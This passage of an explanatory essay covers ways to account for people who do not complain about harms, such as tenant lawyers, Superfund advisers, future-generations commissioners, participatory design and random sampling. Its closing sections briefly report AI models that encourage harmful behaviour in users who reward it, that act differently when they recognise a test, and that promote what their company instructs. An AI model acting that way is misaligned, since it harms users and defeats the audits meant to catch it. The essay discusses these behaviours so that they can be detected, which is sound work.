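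Advocacy weights can give some people a better chance of selection than others without encouraging lying, provided the designers set those chances before anyone reports. The city could use last year's inspections to give each vote from district B five times the weight of a vote from district A. Nobody in either district could then gain by voting dishonestly this year.

However, such a rule gives a mild annoyance the same weight as a serious injury. If 99 people slightly prefer an answer that would badly hurt one other person, following the preference of someone picked at random gives the harmful answer 99 percent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random selection can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total benefit. It did much better on their four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, because few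 people strongly opposed what a majority weakly preferred. It may do worse when harm is shifted, since many people often gain a little from a burden that falls heavily on a few.

Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues developed an approximately strategyproof training method that uses a median of the labelers' estimated preferences. One extreme report can move a median much less than an average. But these protections assume a fixed list of participants, so they don't stop residents of a well-organized district from signing up three times as many neighbors as another district does.

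## Advocates and measurements that do not depend on complaints

If nobody in district B ever phones the city, giving the district's complaints more weight cannot help. Somebody else has to speak for the residents, or the city has to measure the harm itself.

An advocate can argue with officials, delay a decision, or speak for people who don't exist yet. But winning relief for one group may shift harm onto another that has no advocate. The cross-effect, here the change in other people's harm when one group gets help, therefore matters for advocates too.

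### Technical advisers near toxic sites

Superfund is the American program for cleaning up the most dangerous abandoned waste sites. Congress wanted the neighbors to have a say, but few people can interpret a report on groundwater chemistry, so in 1986 it created grants that let a community group hire its own expert. According to *Technical Assistance Grant (TAG)*, the Environmental Protection Agency's guide for its staff, the first grant is worth up to $50,000, and a site can have only one grant at a time.

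Some rules protect the adviser's independence. A group can't get a grant if it takes money from a company that may have to pay for the cleanup, and EPA considers how well the applicants represent the affected community. Other rules make it hard for an unorganized town to apply. The group has to incorporate as a nonprofit, keep accounts that meet federal standards, and contribute a fifth of the cost in money or volunteer time unless EPA waives the contribution. The grant can pay for an adviser to explain the official measurements, but not for new measurements such as soil sampling or medical tests.

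Few communities have used the grants. EPA awarded 151 between 1988 and 1994, when about 1,250 sites were on its list or proposed for it, and gave out $8.2 million of the $33 million budgeted. The agency's inspector general reported these figures in the mid-1990s in *Agency Management of The Superfund Technical Assistance Grant (TAG) Program* and found that information about the grants wasn't reaching community groups. GAO, Congress's auditor, had already warned in *EPA's Superfund TAG Program* (1992) that poor outreach and administration might be discouraging people, although the grants did seem to improve public understanding. By September 2023, EPA had awarded 351 grants at 296 sites, but only 32 were active, according to its *Technical Assistance Grant (TAG) Program*.

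Residents who organize seem to get better cleanups. Daley (2007), in *Citizen groups and scientific decisionmaking*, studied hazardous-waste sites nationwide and adjusted for groups not forming at random. EPA was more likely to choose a cleanup that protected health at sites where residents had formed a grant-funded group or a community advisory group.

That comparison doesn't show whether the improvement harmed other towns. If EPA has a fixed cleanup budget, a more expensive cleanup in one town could delay work in another. Trucks could also take the contaminated soil to a landfill near people with no adviser. A researcher could test for both effects by tracking where the soil went and checking whether nearby cleanups became slower or less thorough after a group formed.

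### Lawyers for tenants facing eviction

The evidence about tenants' lawyers is better because New York City introduced free ones gradually. Before the program, about 1 percent of tenants in the city's housing courts had a lawyer, compared with at least 95 percent of landlords. In 2017 the city began offering free lawyers to tenants with household incomes below twice the federal poverty guideline. The program started in a few ZIP codes and reached all of them in 2022.

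In *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*, Cassidy and Currie (2022) used the gradual rollout to estimate the lawyers' effect on case outcomes. They examined 727,703 cases, according to Princeton University (2022). Tenants who gained a lawyer were 62 percent less likely to receive a judgment giving the landlord possession of their home, and 72 percent less likely to have an eviction warrant issued against them. The effects were larger in poorer places and those with more noncitizens, where people may find it hardest to defend themselves.

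Randomized trials of legal help for tenants have had mixed results, and a large California trial found no effect on eviction orders. Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* that the programs may have worked differently, or that people who join a trial may differ from those who accept a lawyer under New York's program.

Collinson and colleagues also tested for something close to a cross-effect. A lawyer can add months to a case, during which the landlord may receive no rent, and landlords could recover that cost by charging other tenants more. They compared apartment listings on either side of borders between ZIP codes that got the program at different times. Listed rents rose by $6 to $17 a month in the first year and by $22 to $38 in the second, or 0.9 to 1.6 percent. They rose more in areas with higher eviction rates.

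Collinson and colleagues calculate that the average tenant household had a net loss equivalent to nearly $12 a month. That figure already includes the value of protection to tenants who might later lose their income and need a lawyer. The benefits in court would have to be more than twice as large for tenants to gain overall.

If the estimate is right, helping tenants in court raised costs for other renters, so the cross-effect was positive. Those renters weren't necessarily weaker than the tenants the lawyers defended. The credit records of people moving into the area didn't change, so landlords don't seem to have become choosier. Many renters probably each bore a small part of the cost, although $30 a month matters more to a family that can barely pay.

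*The Effect of Access to Council on Evictions*, a separate study of the same program, estimates that evictions fell by 23 percentage points and finds no significant increase in rents. The two rent results may be compatible, since a comparison of whole ZIP codes could easily miss a rise of about 1 percent. Collinson and colleagues' estimate deserves more weight because they compared individual apartments close to each other and found broadly similar effects in Connecticut.

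Both studies also looked for signs that landlords had cut back on maintenance, partly by counting complaints. Neither found a clear increase. But tenants who know they can get a lawyer may complain more readily, so the same number of complaints could come from fewer problems. Inspecting randomly chosen apartments would avoid this problem.

### An office for people not yet born

People who haven't been born yet can't instruct a lawyer, but Wales gave them a public advocate, the Future Generations Commissioner, in the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. The Act requires public bodies to meet today's needs without compromising those of later generations, and the Commissioner advises and encourages these bodies.

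The commissioner's strongest power is to review a public body. The body has to provide evidence and respond to the recommendations, but it doesn't have to follow them. Commissioners have used this power only twice, though the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, has described cases where the threat of a review was enough to get action. The economist Calvin Jones notes that the office has £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector of almost £30 billion. Howe and Jones both gave evidence to the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, for its review of the Act, *Fit for the Future* (2026).

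The committee found good practice in places, but not the system-wide change that the Act's supporters wanted. It heard warnings of "future-generations washing", in which organizations use the language of the Act while working against its aims. Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) reports that public bodies still put short-term budget pressures ahead of long-term thinking. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Senedd for Future Generations* (2026) welcomed the review and proposed new ways to strengthen long-term government.

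It is hard to say how much the office itself has achieved. Several witnesses told the committee that they couldn't establish whether the Act or something else had caused a particular decision. The pandemic, Brexit and rising living costs also drew attention away from long-term goals during the same decade.

Nobody who gave evidence measured a cross-effect, but one dispute shows how it could arise. The commissioner wanted the government to reserve a growing amount of money to prevent future problems. The government refused, partly because it thought long-term planning had to be balanced against providing services now. If the reserved money had come out of hospital care, people who are sick today would have received less care for the benefit of later generations, and some of those patients may be no more able to make themselves heard than people who haven't been born.

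### Choosing the advocate

Unlike tenants, who can refuse a lawyer or complain about a bad one, future people can't dismiss their commissioner. Welsh ministers fund the commissioner's office, although it may need to criticize them. The committee saw this as a threat to the office's independence, especially after a change in accounting rules stopped the commissioner from building reserves to pay for reviews. It recommended that the government consider having the Senedd appoint and fund the commissioner directly, and letting the commissioner bring legal challenges.

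A powerful advocate can also provoke a backlash. Israel's commissioner for future generations could delay legislation. Two researchers told the committee that the office's considerable powers led to its abolition after a single term.

An independent advocate may still want something different from the people it represents. A group of homeowners near a Superfund site might want a fast cleanup that restores property values, while tenants might prefer a slower one that removes more of the contamination. A lawyer who wins a tenant three more months at home has no duty to the next tenant, who may pay higher rent. When the people represented can be reached, the simplest check is to ask a random sample what they want and compare their answers with the advocate's demands. An advocate for future people is more likely to represent them correctly by defending things that almost anyone would need, such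 as clean water, than by predicting their tastes.

### Letting people help write the rule

Another way to avoid relying on complaints is to involve people before a system starts making decisions. In *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, a study of Detroit's food sovereignty movement, Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026) argue that marginalized communities often have little power over a technology until after it has harmed them.

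Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that collects surplus food from shops and sends it to organizations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers sent 70 percent of donations to 20 percent of the organizations, often for convenience. The nonprofit wanted software that would share the food more fairly without making volunteers drive much farther.

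The researchers recruited donors, volunteers, staff of the recipient organizations and staff of 412 Food Rescue. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients and chose which one in each pair should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, neighborhood poverty, how long they had waited, and several other factors. The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's answers, and some participants also wrote their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who finished every session, ten said the fitted model represented them better and five said their own rule did.

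The resulting 23 models then voted on each donation by ranking all the eligible organizations. An organization in position k out of m received m − k points from each model. If one model ranked three pantries A, B, C and another ranked them B, C, A, then B would win with three points, ahead of A with two and C with one. A human dispatcher would see the top 12 and make the final decision.

Lee and colleagues ran the software on records of 1,760 past donations. The table compares its choices with what the dispatchers had done.

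| | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organization | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organization | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In the simulation, organizations that had received the most food got less, those that had received little got more, and volunteers didn't have to drive farther. This shift is the opposite of the one that the argument about complaints predicts. But the simulation doesn't show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips or whether pantries could have used the food.

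The process also corrected the staff's belief, possibly based on complaints, that volunteers cared most about short drives. The volunteers' models varied widely, and one staff member wondered whether the organization had been hearing mainly from those who minded long drives.

However, the people who eat the food took no part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know how the donations reach them, and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Staff from the pantries and shelters spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white, and most of those who answered a survey about their background had a bachelor's degree.

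The clients' representatives also had limited influence. Participants thought some groups should have more say than others, and their average answer gave 46 percent of the votes to 412 Food Rescue, 24 percent to recipient organizations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Three employees shared 412 Food Rescue's votes and eight people shared the recipient organizations' votes, so an employee's vote counted about five times as much as a pantry worker's.

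Most projects give people less control than this one did. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers on "participatory AI" and found that most projects asked people about narrow details instead of letting them make the important design decisions.

### AI models as stand-ins

The models in Pittsburgh voted on behalf of people who had trained them. An easier approach is to ask a general language model to answer as a member of a group, such as an elderly tenant or a blind user. Developers could then collect thousands of objections without recruiting anyone from the group. Researchers have proposed using these simulated respondents in opinion surveys, product tests and the labeling of training data.

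*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compares four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. It finds that models can misportray a group, giving answers that don't reflect how its members see things, and can flatten it, making its members seem more alike than they are. Building a prompt around one identity also risks treating that identity as the whole person.

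Training could plausibly cause both errors. Online text seldom identifies its author, so much of what a model learns about blind people may come from sighted people writing about them. Training also rewards likely answers, which can make unusual ones too rare. Suppose 70 percent of B's residents want trucks to come early in the evening, and 30 percent, who work nights, want them after midnight. If a stand-in always gives the most likely answer, a thousand simulated residents will all ask for early trucks.

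Newer models may do better than these four, which are now old. But Wang and colleagues argue that the problems come from how developers train language models, so newer models trained the same way may still have them.

Two studies from 2026 are indirectly relevant. Srewa and colleagues successfully used stand-ins to test adaptive weights, but real people would benefit only to the extent that the model's predictions matched their views. All but one of the customer-service models that Jiang and colleagues tested promoted whatever the company told them to. A stand-in that takes instructions from the company it criticizes could be just as easy for that company to control, although the one exception suggests that developers can prevent this.

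Stand-ins seem more useful for warning about possible harms than for voting. A model that reads a dismissal letter can point out that the employee might lose health insurance without knowing what dismissed employees think in general. A person can then check the warning. But if developers trained a chatbot to minimize the stand-in's objections, the chatbot could learn to write letters that hurt the employee in ways the stand-in misses.

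### Measuring a random sample

A city can also learn about people who never complain by choosing households at random and finding out what is happening to them. Let yᵢ be the harm at household i, and let πᵢ be the chance that the city picks that household. The estimate of total harm is the sum over the households picked:

estimated harm = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

Household i adds yᵢ / πᵢ to the estimate if the city picks it and nothing otherwise. On average it adds πᵢ × yᵢ / πᵢ = yᵢ, which is its harm. The reporting rate doesn't appear in the calculation. The arithmetic is the same as for an advocacy weight, except that the city sets πᵢ itself.

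Suppose district B has 5,000 households. An inspector visits 200 of them at random and finds that trucks wake 60. The city can then estimate that trucks wake 30 percent of the district's households, or 1,500, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If each visit costs $50, the survey costs $10,000. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many visits and cost $40,000.

Rare harms take many more visits to find. If a chemical leak affects one household in 1,000, a sample of 200 households will miss it about 82 percent of the time. The city would need about 3,000 visits for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one affected household. Complaints are a better way to find such harms, provided somebody notices the problem and dares to call.

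Surveys can also undercount harm, because some people won't open the door. If trucks wake 30 percent of households, but fear of the landlord keeps half of those households from answering while everyone else cooperates, about 18 percent of respondents will report being woken. That is too low, but much closer to the truth than a count from a phone line that only one affected household in 200 calls.

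Noise meters on randomly chosen streets don't need anyone's cooperation, though they measure sound rather than lost sleep. Random checks also work for decisions such as insurance denials, but they can burden people, as the IRS's random audits burdened honest taxpayers.

For housing, the US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of New York households every three years, whether or not anyone has complained. Collinson and colleagues used the survey's answers from 3,050 renters to estimate rents and incomes in the areas that got free lawyers.

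People affected by someone else's chatbot are harder to sample because no company has a list of them. An employee may not know that software wrote the dismissal letter. A public agency could ask a random sample of recently dismissed workers what happened to them, then compare employers that use such software with similar ones that don't. The survey would still miss workers who aren't on the agency's list, such as those paid in cash.

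### Performing only where someone measures

Once a measurement affects someone's pay or a model's training, it becomes another target. This happened with China's river monitors and America's part-time air monitors. If the city leaves its noise meters on the same 20 streets, the routing software can learn to keep those streets quiet.

Moving the meters at random makes this harder. Suppose a trucking contractor saves $100 a night by driving through B against the rules, and the city checks one night in 20. If the contractor can't predict which night, a fine of more than $2,000 makes the shortcut lose money on average. If the contractor knows the schedule, no fine is large enough to deter it, because its trucks can follow the rules on that night and take the shortcut on the other 19.

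The same applies to auditing AI. In Williams and Carroll's experiments, standard tests missed a model that encouraged harmful behavior only in the 2 percent of users who rewarded it. A random sample of 100 real conversations would have an 87 percent chance of including at least one of those users, and a sample of 300 would almost certainly include one. Someone would have to read each conversation, because one or two bad answers hardly change an average. Users would need to agree to this or trust the company to remove private details.

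A model might also behave well when it recognizes a test. Auditors can prevent this by waiting until conversations have ended to choose which ones to read, so that nothing in a conversation reveals whether anyone will check it. The city could do the same by having every truck record its route and deciding the next morning which routes to inspect.
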